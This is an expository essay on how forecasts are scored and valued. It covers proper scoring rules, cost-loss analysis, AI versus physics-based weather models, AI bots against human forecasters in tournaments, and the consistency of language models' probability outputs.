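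A: (250 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 750 × 0.067 × 0.933) ÷ 1,000 = 0.107,

B: (500 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 500 × 0 × 1) ÷ 1,000 = 0.120.

Lower is better, so A has the better score. Someone who said 20% every night would score 0.160. Both forecasters improve on this by sorting the nights into groups whose frost rates differ from the base rate. Resolution measures how large those differences are. A's resolution is 0.053 and B's is 0.040, and subtracting each from 0.160 gives that forecaster's score.

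Suppose a frost destroys $100 worth of fruit in an unprotected orchard, and a grower can prevent the damage by running sprinklers for $5 a night, which gives a cost-loss ratio of 0.05. Without forecasts, the grower would run the sprinklers every night for a total of $5,000. A perfect forecast would cut this to $1,000. Both of A's probabilities are above 5%, so a grower who follows A also runs the sprinklers every night, and A is worth nothing. B rules out frost on 500 nights, so a grower who follows B spends $2,500 and saves $2,500 of the possible $4,000, or 62.5%.

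A second grower has only heaters, which cost $50 a night, so the ratio is 0.5. Without forecasts this grower would never protect and would lose $20,000. Perfect forecasts would cut this to $10,000. Following A means spending $12,500 to heat on 250 nights and losing $5,000 to the 50 frosts A misses. The total is $17,500, which saves $2,500, or 25% of what perfect forecasts would save. B never gives a probability above 40%, so this grower would never heat on B's advice, and B is worth nothing to them.

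| Cost-loss ratio | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0% | 62.5% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 62.5% |
| 0.20 (the base rate) | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| 0.30 | 54% | 36% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 0% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |

Growers with a ratio below 0.2 are better off with B, and those with a ratio between 0.2 and 0.6 are better off with A. If a weather service replaced B with A, its Brier score would improve, but the grower with sprinklers would lose all the benefit of B's forecasts. This can happen because neither forecaster's groups can be produced by merging the other's. A can identify nights when frost is more likely than not, and B can identify nights when it won't happen. If merging A's groups produced B's, no grower would prefer B.

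The growers here can act on the probabilities as given. Suppose instead that A had forecast 90% on the nights when the true rate was 60%. A grower with a ratio of 0.7 would then protect on those nights, at a total cost of $22,500, compared with $20,000 for never protecting. A standard value curve would hide this loss, because the evaluator chooses the best threshold for each ratio after seeing the outcomes. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which evaluates an AI system that forecasts extreme rain up to six hours ahead, draws its curves this way, so they show what users could gain if someone corrected the probabilities for them. *Probabilistic Transformers* instead uses each ratio as the threshold, so poor calibration lowers the curve, which shows what users gain by acting on the probabilities uncorrected.

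Actual users may get less value than either curve suggests. *What is the true value of forecasts?* models people who learn by trial and error whether to rely on a forecast, without knowing its statistics. They get less value than the standard model predicts, and the shortfall is greatest for users with intermediate cost-loss ratios and forecasts of intermediate skill.

A model can also score well on a measure of accuracy but be poor at predicting the event its users care about. Aitken, Tippett and colleagues (2026), in *Can we create a 'race to the top' for weather forecasts*, imagine an agriculture minister who picks a forecasting model for farmers because its errors in rainfall amount are small. The model often predicts a little drizzle on dry days, a fault found in several leading AI models. This hardly affects the average error, but the model predicts more than twice as many wet days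 as actually occur. Farmers who need a dry day to harvest would see few in the forecast.

### Proper scores as averages over users

The two growers disagree about A and B, but a score has to rank one above the other. A proper score does this by adding up the losses of users with different cost-loss ratios, and its formula determines each user's weight.

Let *c* be a user's cost-loss ratio, and measure money in units of *L*, so that protection costs *c* and an unprotected event costs 1. Compared with a user of perfect forecasts, this user loses *c* on a false alarm and 1 − *c* on a miss. A user who trusts the reported probability *q* acts when *c* is below *q*. If the event happens, everyone with *c* above *q* has a miss. If it doesn't happen, everyone with *c* below *q* has a false alarm. For users spread evenly over the ratios from 0 to 1, the average loss is therefore

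∫ (1 − *c*) d*c* from *q* to 1 = (1 − *q*)²/2 if the event happens,

∫ *c* d*c* from 0 to *q* = *q*²/2 if it doesn't.

The Brier score charges (1 − *q*)² and *q*² in the same two cases, so it is exactly twice the average loss.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) appears to leave out the factor of 2. Its theorem equates the Brier score with the average loss, but under the costs it defines, the average loss is half the Brier score. The omission can't change which forecaster ranks higher, but it would double any estimate of monetary loss based on the Brier score. B's score of 0.12 corresponds to an average avoidable loss of 6% of *L*, not 12%.

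The same reasoning works for other proper scores. Let *s*₁(*q*) be the penalty for reporting *q* when the event happens and *s*₀(*q*) the penalty when it doesn't. A forecaster who believes *p* expects a penalty of *p* *s*₁(*q*) + (1 − *p*) *s*₀(*q*), which under a proper score is lowest at *q* = *p*. If the penalties vary smoothly, the slope at that point must be zero:

*p* *s*₁′(*p*) + (1 − *p*) *s*₀′(*p*) = 0.

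Rearranging shows that *s*₀′(*p*)/*p* equals −*s*₁′(*p*)/(1 − *p*). Call this shared quantity *w*(*p*). If a perfect forecast has no penalty, integrating gives

*s*₁(*q*) = ∫ (1 − *c*) *w*(*c*) d*c* from *q* to 1,

*s*₀(*q*) = ∫ *c* *w*(*c*) d*c* from 0 to *q*.

These are the same users' losses as before, except that a user with ratio *c* now has weight *w*(*c*). The weight can't be negative, because then some forecasters would improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. Any non-negative weights give a proper score, since an honest report minimises every user's expected loss.

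In 1989 the statistician Mark Schervish proved the general result for every regular proper score for a yes/no event, including scores that jump instead of varying smoothly. A score is regular if its penalty can be infinite only when the forecaster had called the actual outcome impossible. Flores and colleagues trace the integral to 1966 work by Shuford and others, and credit Schervish with recognising that it adds up decisions at different cost ratios.

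For the Brier score, *s*₀(*q*) = *q*², so *w* is 2 at every ratio. For the logarithmic score, *s*₀(*q*) = −ln(1 − *q*), so *w* is 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which is 4 at a ratio of 0.5, about 21 at 0.05 and 101 at 0.01. The logarithmic score therefore gives far more weight to users with extreme ratios. Its weights add up to infinity, so it is strictly a weighted sum and not an average. The percentage of correct forecasts puts all its weight on users with a ratio of 0.5.

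These weights can reverse a ranking. On the 1,000 nights, B has the better log score (0.337 against A's 0.352), but A has the better Brier score. Both scores are strictly proper and both forecasters are calibrated. The scores disagree because the log score gives more weight to growers with low ratios, who prefer B, so choosing between the scores means deciding which growers' losses count for more.

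AI researchers mostly judge models by accuracy, the percentage of correct answers. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers that tested yes/no classifiers reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% reported proper scores such as Brier's. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) show in *Every pooling rule has its world* that accuracy can miss large differences between probabilities. When two sources give probabilities of 30% and 80% for the same claim, different rules for combining them give results from 55% to 86%. A user with a threshold of 50% would act on any of these results, but one with a cost-loss ratio of 0.7 would act on 86% and not on 55%.

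Because the Brier score weights all ratios equally, the Brier skill score can also be read as a share of money saved. If users are spread evenly over all ratios and each has the same amount to lose, it is the share of a perfect forecast's total savings that the actual forecasts give them. This share is 1 − 0.107/0.160, or 0.33, for A and 0.25 for B. Palmer and Richardson describe the skill score as the average of the value curve, which isn't quite right, since the curve averages only 0.21 for A and 0.19 for B. Each point on the curve is a share of one user's own possible savings, so a simple average counts users with little to gain as much as users with a lot to gain.

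Palmer and Richardson extend the idea with a score that averages Brier skill over all possible rainfall thresholds. On this measure, the value of ECMWF's ensemble had doubled in 15 years. They write that if perfect forecasts would save the European economy €100 billion, a rise in the score from 0.1 to 0.2 would increase the savings from €10 billion to €20 billion.

That figure depends on users' ratios being spread evenly between 0 and 1, and they probably aren't. For more than 20 mm of rain in a day, which had a base rate of 2%, Richardson reports a Brier skill score of only 0.06. Yet the users who benefited most, those with low ratios, got about 60% of the possible savings. Most ratios between 0 and 1 belong to hypothetical users for whom such a rare event would hardly ever justify protection.

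### Murphy diagrams and plausible ratios

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose weights can plot the average avoidable loss against the cost-loss ratio. Statisticians call this plot a Murphy diagram, after Allan Murphy. A lower curve is better, and the area under the curve is half the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is never above another's, no user has a reason to prefer the other forecaster, and no proper score will rank the other higher. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

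The curves for A and B cross at 0.2. With a ratio of 0.05, a user of A loses 0.040 per night compared with perfect forecasts, and a user of B loses 0.015. With a ratio of 0.5, the losses are 0.075 for A and 0.100 for B. The diagram shows the size of each loss, whereas a value curve divides it by what the user could have saved.

Evaluators often know roughly which ratios are realistic, even if they can't name an exact one. Medical statisticians have criticised the Brier score for including thresholds that no doctor would consider. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that averages only over ratios from *a* to *b*. Any forecast below *a* is raised to *a*, and any forecast above *b* is lowered to *b*. With the missing factor of 2 restored, their formula becomes

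average loss = [mean of (*y* − *q*\*)² − mean of (*y* − *y*\*)²] ÷ 2(*b* − *a*),

where *y* is the outcome, 1 or 0, and the asterisk marks a number moved into the range. For ratios between 0.01 and 0.2, a range that covers all the real-world examples Richardson collects, the average loss is 0.0489 for A and 0.0315 for B. B is now clearly better, although A has the better Brier score.

Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal in real data. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a certain level, but the recommended level varies from 1.66% to 3%. The study compared four prediction models, one of which had been tuned for decisions at 2%. Over all ratios, the tuned model had the worst Brier score, 0.0415 against 0.0263 for each of the others. Between 1.66% and 3% it had the best score, 0.000545 against 0.000662, and it remained the best when the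 limits of the range changed moderately.

The restricted score does not measure how well forecasts serve users whose decision thresholds fall outside the range. When the range starts at 1.66%, it gives forecasts of 0.1% and 1% the same score, so it is proper but not strictly proper. This does no harm if doctors use the tuned model only to decide about tamoxifen. Someone who used the model's probabilities for a decision with a much higher threshold would get worse advice than from the other three models. A general-purpose adviser has no single range, because its users face very different decisions.

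### ECMWF's physics-based and AI models in twelve cities

ECMWF now runs an AI model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model. AI weather models do very well on simple measures such as mean squared error, but Bröcker and colleagues say researchers are only beginning to understand where and when the forecasts are useful. *Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecasts under Compounding Extremes* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) tests this by comparing the relative economic value of AIFS and IFS HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast.

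According to the World Bank's *README* (2026) for the study's code, the researchers checked temperature and wind forecasts from March 2024 to March 2025, each made five days ahead, against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a model. They counted a value as extreme if it was in the top 10%, or the top 5% in a further test. Both models gave single forecasts without probabilities, so each forecast either predicted an extreme or didn't.

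The cities were Bangkok, Delhi, Dhaka, Hanoi, Islamabad and Mumbai in Asia, and Athens, Madrid, Milan, Rome, Seville and Valencia in southern Europe, according to *AI and Traditional Forecasts Deliver Different Economic Benefits, Study Finds*, Devdiscourse's news summary of the study.

The standard cost-loss model assigns the same loss, *L*, to every miss. Olivetti and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic for extremes that come close together, because the damage compounds as infrastructure and emergency services become overwhelmed. They therefore added a penalty that grows with each consecutive miss, using growth factors of 2 and 4. With a factor of 2, each miss in a run adds twice the loss of the one before, so three in a row add up to *L* + 2*L* + 4*L* = 7*L*, compared with 3*L* for three separate misses. With a factor of 4, three in a row add up to 21*L*.

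With such penalties, the order of the errors matters as well as their number. Two models could have identical tables of hits, misses and false alarms, yet one could be much less valuable because its misses came close together. The Brier score doesn't reflect this because it averages the errors of individual forecasts, so their order doesn't affect it.

Alongside the city results, the study includes theoretical estimates of the number of runs, calculated as if errors were independent. Under that assumption, a model that missed an extreme on 2% of days would have a run of exactly three misses about once in 360 years. This probably understates the problem, because a heatwave can last for days, and a model that misjudges the weather pattern behind it may well miss several days in a row.

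A second penalty grows with consecutive false alarms and represents users' declining trust. It is only approximate, because the actual harm from lost trust depends on whether extreme weather arrives while people are ignoring the forecasts.

In some southern European cities, the physics-based model IFS HRES caught more of the extremes, while the AI model AIFS gave fewer false alarms. Olivetti and colleagues conclude that IFS HRES suits users whose protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, and AIFS suits users whose protection costs more. The cost-loss model gives the boundary between these groups. Suppose, hypothetically, that IFS HRES catches 5 more extremes over a year but gives 15 more false alarms. If *c* is the cost of protection divided by the loss it would prevent, each extra hit saves 1 − *c* and each extra false alarm costs *c*. IFS HRES is then better when 5(1 − *c*) is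 greater than 15*c*, or when *c* is below 0.25. Penalties for repeated misses should raise this boundary, and penalties for repeated false alarms should lower it.

Devdiscourse reports that for temperature, AIFS was often more valuable in cities such as Bangkok and Mumbai, while IFS HRES did better in places such as Rome and Athens. Forecasts of extreme wind were generally worth less than those of extreme temperature, and some had little or no value when penalties rose steeply.

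These results are more useful as a guide to method than as a guide to which model a city should use. One year has only about 36 days in the top 10%, and far fewer long runs of errors. Bröcker and colleagues warn against drawing firm conclusions from evaluations that cover only a year or a few years. The study also assumes a range of costs and penalties instead of measuring what protection costs in each city, and its conclusions are very sensitive to these assumptions.

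The difference between the two models may partly reflect how AI models are trained. Bröcker and colleagues note that many AI models produce overly smooth forecasts. A model trained to minimize squared error can reduce that error by avoiding extreme values when the outcome is uncertain, which would lead to fewer false alarms and more misses. If so, AIFS and IFS HRES differ partly in the threshold built into their single forecasts, and a city has to pick the model whose threshold is closer to its own. Calibrated probabilities from either model would let a city with cheap protection act at a 5% probability and one with expensive protection wait for 40%.

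## AI forecasters in public tournaments

Weather models forecast the same few kinds of event every day, whereas entrants in forecasting tournaments give probabilities for almost anything with a checkable answer, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver this quarter or whether a company will file to go public by March. They submit their forecasts before the outcome is known, and the organisers score them afterwards. Language models now compete in these tournaments alongside some of the best human forecasters. The humans were clearly ahead in mid-2025, but by 2026 the results were too close to show which group was better.

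Testing AI forecasters on open questions keeps the answer from leaking to the model, because nobody knows the outcome yet. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a test on past events can leak the answer. The outcome may be in the model's training data, or the material the model works from may contain information from after the forecast date.

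### Bots and professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. It picks these "Pros" for their excellent records on the site and for explaining their forecasts clearly. The AI systems are bots built around language models, mostly by outside developers.

*FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) reports that 173 bots forecast on 297 scored questions in spring 2026. Ten Pros forecast on 99 of these, which Metaculus drew at random from each week's list. The Pros had three days per question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of that time and could not see what the Pros had written. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on the other questions, so luck on the shared 99 could not help a bot get selected. It then combined the forecasts within each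 team, using the median for yes/no questions.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability).

This score is the bots' logarithmic score minus the Pros', so it is negative when the Pros do better. Suppose the Pros give an event an 80% chance and the bots give it 75%. The bots get −6.5 if it happens and +22.3 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 80%, the bots average −0.7.

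Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, brings the series up to date:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 (worked out from the p-value) |

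If the bots scored −20.03 on every question, they would give the actual outcome 41% when the Pros gave it 50%. If they scored −0.26, they would give it 49.9%.

Individual Pros did better than the team result suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot in summer 2026, down from nine in spring. The bot team did worse when more bots were added, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 against the Pros.

### What a statistical tie shows

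The p-value for the summer result was 0.935. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would turn up in 93.5% of samples like this one. This does not mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. A large p-value can come from a small true difference or from too little data. Here, the p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the true gap could plausibly lie anywhere between −6.6 and 6.1. Few users would call a gap of −6.6 a tie. If the Pros' probabilities were exactly right, the bots would get that gap by giving 63% to events that happen 80% of the time.

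An evaluator who wants to show that two forecasters are equally good has to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fit inside that margin. If scores varied as much as they did in the spring tournament, narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 1,300 questions instead of 99.

The evidence for improvement over time is much stronger. The intervals for mid-2025 and spring 2026 don't overlap, so the bots caught up substantially in under a year. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

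The average score also doesn't show how the two teams' errors differed. In spring the Pros had the better score on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. If each team had been equally likely to win each question, and the questions were independent, a split this lopsided would occur only about 1% of the time. The Pros were probably the better guide on a typical question, and the bots made up for it with large wins on a few.

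The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. People came first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and an AI system came third (Alexander 2026, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). By 20 August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first (de Neufville 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). They finished first and second in September, and AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with one of the competing AI companies, considers the Cups closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

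Ranks in the Cup also depend on how many questions entrants answer. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, in the top 3%. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that it also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions. Everyone who beat it was therefore in that smaller group, where it ranked below the median.

### ForecastBench and the market price

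ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. Half of its questions are generated from templates using data series such as share prices. The other half come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from forecasting sites such as Metaculus. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions, which no AI had done before. The one-sided p-value for Cassi was 0.41. The Institute describes the results as more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

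This tie is harder to interpret than the one on Metaculus because the superforecasters and the AI systems did not answer the same questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the scores from the public data. Thirty-nine superforecasters had forecast once, in July 2024, and only 57 of their market questions had since resolved. Those 57 make up half of their overall score. The AI systems answered later questions, so the benchmark has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the squared error of the market price from the forecaster's squared error. The Institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable as the human forecasts age, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

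Forecasters on ForecastBench also see a recent market price with each market question. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that nobody has checked whether the top systems forecast independently or merely process these prices. It cites an earlier finding that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices.

Dominus calculated that a forecaster who copied the market price would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi 76.6. The Institute's basic models typically scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it. Of 527 entries with enough data, 442 did significantly worse than the price they saw, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecasters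 came closest, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 when tested alone. Dominus argues that testing them alone is fair because other people had singled them out beforehand. That seems right, and it suggests that both add information that the price lacks.

A user who can look up a prediction market's price for free benefits only from what an AI forecast adds to that price. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that equalled the superforecasters on ForecastBench but was less accurate than busy prediction markets. A blend of its forecasts with the market's was still more accurate than the market alone.

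### Splitting the Brier score

Two forecasters with the same Brier score can need to improve in quite different ways. In 1973 Murphy found a way to split the score into parts that show what each forecaster needs to improve.

Group the questions by the probability the model gave. In one group, let *q* be that probability and *r* the share of events that happened. Over all the questions together, let *o* be the base rate. For an outcome *y*, coded 1 or 0, write the error *q* − *y* as (*q* − *r*) + (*r* − *y*). When this is squared and averaged over the group, the cross-term disappears, because *r* − *y* averages zero. That leaves

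mean of (*q* − *y*)² = (*q* − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

Now average over the groups, giving each a weight in proportion to its size. The average of *r* is *o*, and the average of *r*² is *o*² plus the average of (*r* − *o*)². Substituting these gives

Brier score = average of (*q* − *r*)² − average of (*r* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first term is calibration error. The second is resolution, which improves the score by lowering it. The last depends only on the base rate and equals the score of a forecaster who always states the base rate.

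Take an overconfident model with 100 questions. It gives 0.9 on 40 of them, of which 28 happen (70%), and 0.1 on the other 60, of which 12 happen (20%). The base rate is 40%. The terms are

- calibration error: 0.4 × (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.022,
- resolution: 0.4 × (0.7 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0.2 − 0.4)² = 0.060,
- base-rate term: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240,

and the Brier score is 0.022 − 0.060 + 0.240 = 0.202.

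Recalibration replaces each stated probability with the rate at which such events happen. Here 0.9 becomes 0.7 and 0.1 becomes 0.2, which reduces the first term to zero and the score to 0.180. The other two terms don't contain *q*, so relabelling the groups can't change them. To get below 0.180, the model has to sort the questions better, which takes new information or better reasoning about what it already has. Recalibration can worsen the score if it merges groups. Changing every forecast to 0.4 would remove both the calibration error and the resolution, raising the score to 0.240.

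Recalibrating the model helps only some users. Without recalibration, a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.8 would act on a forecast of 0.9, although the true rate of 70% is too low to justify acting. A user with a ratio of 0.15 would wrongly ignore a forecast of 0.1. Users with ratios between 0.2 and 0.7 make the same choices with or without recalibration.

The correction must be estimated from earlier questions, since nobody knows the rates in advance, and small samples make the estimate imprecise. With 40 questions, an observed rate of 70% is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 85%. Even a perfectly calibrated model that gave 0.7 and 0.2 on these 100 questions would show a calibration error of about 0.004 on average, by chance alone.

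Language models can err in the opposite direction from this example. Alur and colleagues found that theirs gave forecasts too close to 50%, such as 60% when 85% would have been right. They corrected this with Platt scaling, a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50% along a smooth curve. Because the curve never turns two different forecasts into the same one, it does not change resolution. Bot makers who answered Metaculus's survey after the spring tournament disagreed about whether such corrections help.

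### One model, five scoring rules

For *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, researchers trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the same 7,076 questions drawn from news events, rewarding each copy with a different proper score. Each copy made eight forecasts per question, and training reinforced the forecasts that scored better than the average of the eight. The researchers then tested every copy on 965 new questions, 28.5% of which had the answer "yes".

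| Trained on | Brier score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical score | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) score | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No extra training | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Calibration error here is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed rates, without squaring. Discrimination is the chance that the forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. It depends only on how the forecasts rank by probability, so the kind of recalibration described above doesn't change it.

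The copy trained on the logarithmic score has almost the same Brier score as the copy trained on the Brier score, but it is better calibrated and worse at telling likely events from unlikely ones. A developer who planned to recalibrate would prefer the Brier-trained copy, because recalibration can fix its calibration but not the other copy's weaker ability to tell those events apart.

The Beta scores concentrate on particular users. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to users with low cost-loss ratios, peaking at 0.125, and Beta(8,8) gives most weight to those with ratios near 0.5. The copy trained on Beta(8,8) had by far the worst calibration of the five, perhaps because that rule hardly penalises a forecast of 5% for an event that has a 15% chance.

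A further analysis split the errors into bias, information and noise, where noise is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcomes. The copy trained on the logarithmic score was the least noisy, while the one trained on the Brier score used more information. Noise matters more to someone who acts on a single answer than to someone who averages many, because averaging can cancel much of it.

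Most of these results come from one training run per rule, so some of the differences may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the logarithmic and Brier training with three random seeds, the small differences in overall scores changed from seed to seed, but the contrast between low noise and high information remained. The copies also wrote answers of very different lengths, and the longer reasoning may explain part of the apparent effect of the scoring rule.

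### Scores and betting returns

Prediction markets can be used to measure a forecast's value in money. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, did this with Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on events from the prediction market Kalshi. Every model received the same news and the same market prices. The researchers then bet an imaginary dollar on each proposition, choosing the side that looked like the better bet given the model's probability. An average return of 1 means breaking even.

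| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | 0.943 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | 0.864 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | 0.909 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | 0.883 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | 0.805 |
| Market price | 0.187 | 0.069 | 0.899 |

These are models from 2025, tested on 1,367 events. The three measures rank them differently. Grok-4 comes second on the Brier score and fourth on returns, and Claude Sonnet 4 is the best calibrated but third on the Brier score. Many of the gaps are within the margin of error, which is ±0.10 for Claude's return. Even GPT-5, which did best on two of the three measures, would have lost almost six cents per dollar.

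Yang and colleagues equate their calibration error with Murphy's first term, which is slightly imprecise because they average the gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies, while Murphy averages the squares of those gaps. For the overconfident model above, the calibration error is 0.14 and Murphy's term is 0.022, and only Murphy's term can be subtracted from a Brier score.

A forecaster can have a better score but lower returns, because a bet depends only on whether the forecast is above or below the market price. If an event has a 60% chance, and a contract that pays $1 if it happens costs 50 cents, a forecaster who gives 95% buys the contract and gets back $1.20 per dollar on average. One who gives 49% bets the other way and gets back 80 cents, despite having the better expected Brier score (0.252, against 0.363 for the first; lower is better). In the cost-loss model,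 someone buying that contract is a user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.5. The market price sets the ratio for each bet, and even a large error doesn't reduce the expected return if the forecast is on the same side of the price as the true probability.

Some developers now say they make a lot of money from such bets. Alexander met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Traders who lost everything with a similar system are less likely to mention it, so stories like this are weaker evidence than a test that includes every bet.

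Prophet Arena's rule also requires a bet on every proposition, however small the apparent advantage. A real trader could choose to bet only when the model's forecast was far from the market price. The returns therefore measure the value of the forecasts to someone who follows this rather poor strategy.

### One event, two answers

All these tests assume that a system gives one probability for each event. In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) tested what happens when someone asks for the same probability in two ways. They generated 1,000 artificial worlds, each a small population divided into four groups, with stated counts and some evidence. The exact probability of any event can be calculated from this information, so Chen and Li could measure the error in every answer without waiting for an outcome.

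One of the four systems tested was Jev, an online service that returns probabilities for use in decisions. It has one interface for yes/no events and another for choosing among listed options. In one world, the true probability of an event was 0.694. Given the same facts, Jev returned 0.84 through the yes/no interface and 0.97 through the other.

Chen and Li then tied the answers to a decision in which the user can say yes, say no or defer. The penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.10 for deferring and zero for a right answer, so answering is worthwhile only with at least 90% confidence. In the example, the first interface leads the user to defer, for a penalty of 0.10, while the second leads the user to say yes, for an expected penalty of 0.306. Across the 1,000 worlds, switching interface changed Jev's action in 32.8% of valid pairs. The figure was 14.9% for Kev, an open system that assigns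 probabilities to listed options, and 34.2% for the standard version of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open language model. The unrefined version of Qwen never changed its action, but only because it always deferred.

Averaging the two answers looks like an obvious remedy. If *p* and *p*′ are the answers, *m* is their average and *q* is the true probability, then

½[(*p* − *q*)² + (*p*′ − *q*)²] = (*m* − *q*)² + ¼(*p* − *p*′)².

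The left side is the expected squared error of picking one of the two answers at random. The last term can't be negative, so the average always does at least as well, and does better whenever the answers differ. The expected Brier score improves by the same amount, since using it only adds *q*(1 − *q*) to both sides.

As with the frost forecasts, a better Brier score can leave some users worse off. In the example, averaging lowers the squared error from 0.049 to 0.045. But the average, 0.905, is just over the 90% the user needs to say yes, and the expected loss rises from 0.203, for an interface picked at random, to 0.306. Averaging helps a second user, for whom deferring means a loss of 0.05. That user needs 95% confidence to say yes, so they defer at 0.905, and their expected loss falls from 0.178 to 0.05.

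Over all the worlds, with a loss of 0.10 for deferring, Jev's expected loss was 0.134 when an interface was picked at random and 0.099 when the interfaces were averaged. The yes/no interface alone did slightly better, at 0.097. Across the four systems and five deferral losses, averaging was worse than a random pick in 3 of 20 cases, and in all three the user would have done better to ignore the system and always defer. A finer search found deferral losses at which averaging was worse than a random pick even though the system was useful, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

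Three of the four systems were small models, and the worlds were much simpler than real questions, so we can't assume the percentages apply to leading AI advisers. Yang and colleagues found that most of their larger models gave stable probabilities when the prompt's wording changed. The mathematics, however, holds for any system that gives two answers.

### Consistency without a single belief

Consistency, in Murphy's sense, is how closely a forecast matches what the forecaster believes. Jev gave probabilities of 0.84 and 0.97 for the same event on the same evidence, so it isn't clear which one it would have to report to be consistent, or whether either reflects a belief.

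The proof that proper scores reward honesty takes the forecaster's belief as given and works out what they should report. Training does not adjust the report separately from the belief, because it changes whatever produces the report. The five copies of GPT-OSS-120B were trained under scoring rules that all reward honesty, yet they ended up giving different probabilities. At most one set of probabilities can have matched what the original model "really" believed, and nothing in the training favoured a match.

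Many systems compute their final forecast from several model answers. Metaculus's standard bots ask a model for five forecasts and submit a combination. Alur and colleagues' system runs several agents, has another agent investigate their disagreements, and then applies a statistical correction. It may report 85% when every agent gave between 60% and 70%. If the correction is based on the system's track record, the 85% is the better forecast, even though a human forecaster who made the same adjustment would seem to be exaggerating.

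It makes more sense to treat the whole procedure as the adviser, including the wording of the request and any averaging or correction. An evaluator can then test the procedure for consistency. Equivalent requests should give the same probability, and the probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. Chen and Li's systems often failed the second test badly. For the standard Qwen model, the two probabilities added up to 180% on average. The developer also has to settle on the procedure before the outcomes are known, or it is easy to pick whichever version happened to do well. Similarly, a user who wants a high probability can rephrase the question until they get one.

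A system could pass these tests and still be inaccurate. Kev's two answers differed by only 0.06 on average and Jev's by 0.19, yet Kev's average error was 0.29 and Jev's was 0.19. Across the four systems, disagreement between the answers accounted for 11% to 52% of the average error. The rest was error that both answers shared, which asking again would not reveal.

### Which questions tournaments ask

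A score depends on the set of questions as much as on the forecaster. Suppose the overconfident model also answers 100 easy questions, giving each event a 1% chance, and none of them happens. Its Brier score halves, from 0.202 to 0.101. The base rate falls to 20%, which lowers the reference score to 0.160. The skill score still rises from 0.16 to 0.37, although the model is no better at the first 100 questions than before.

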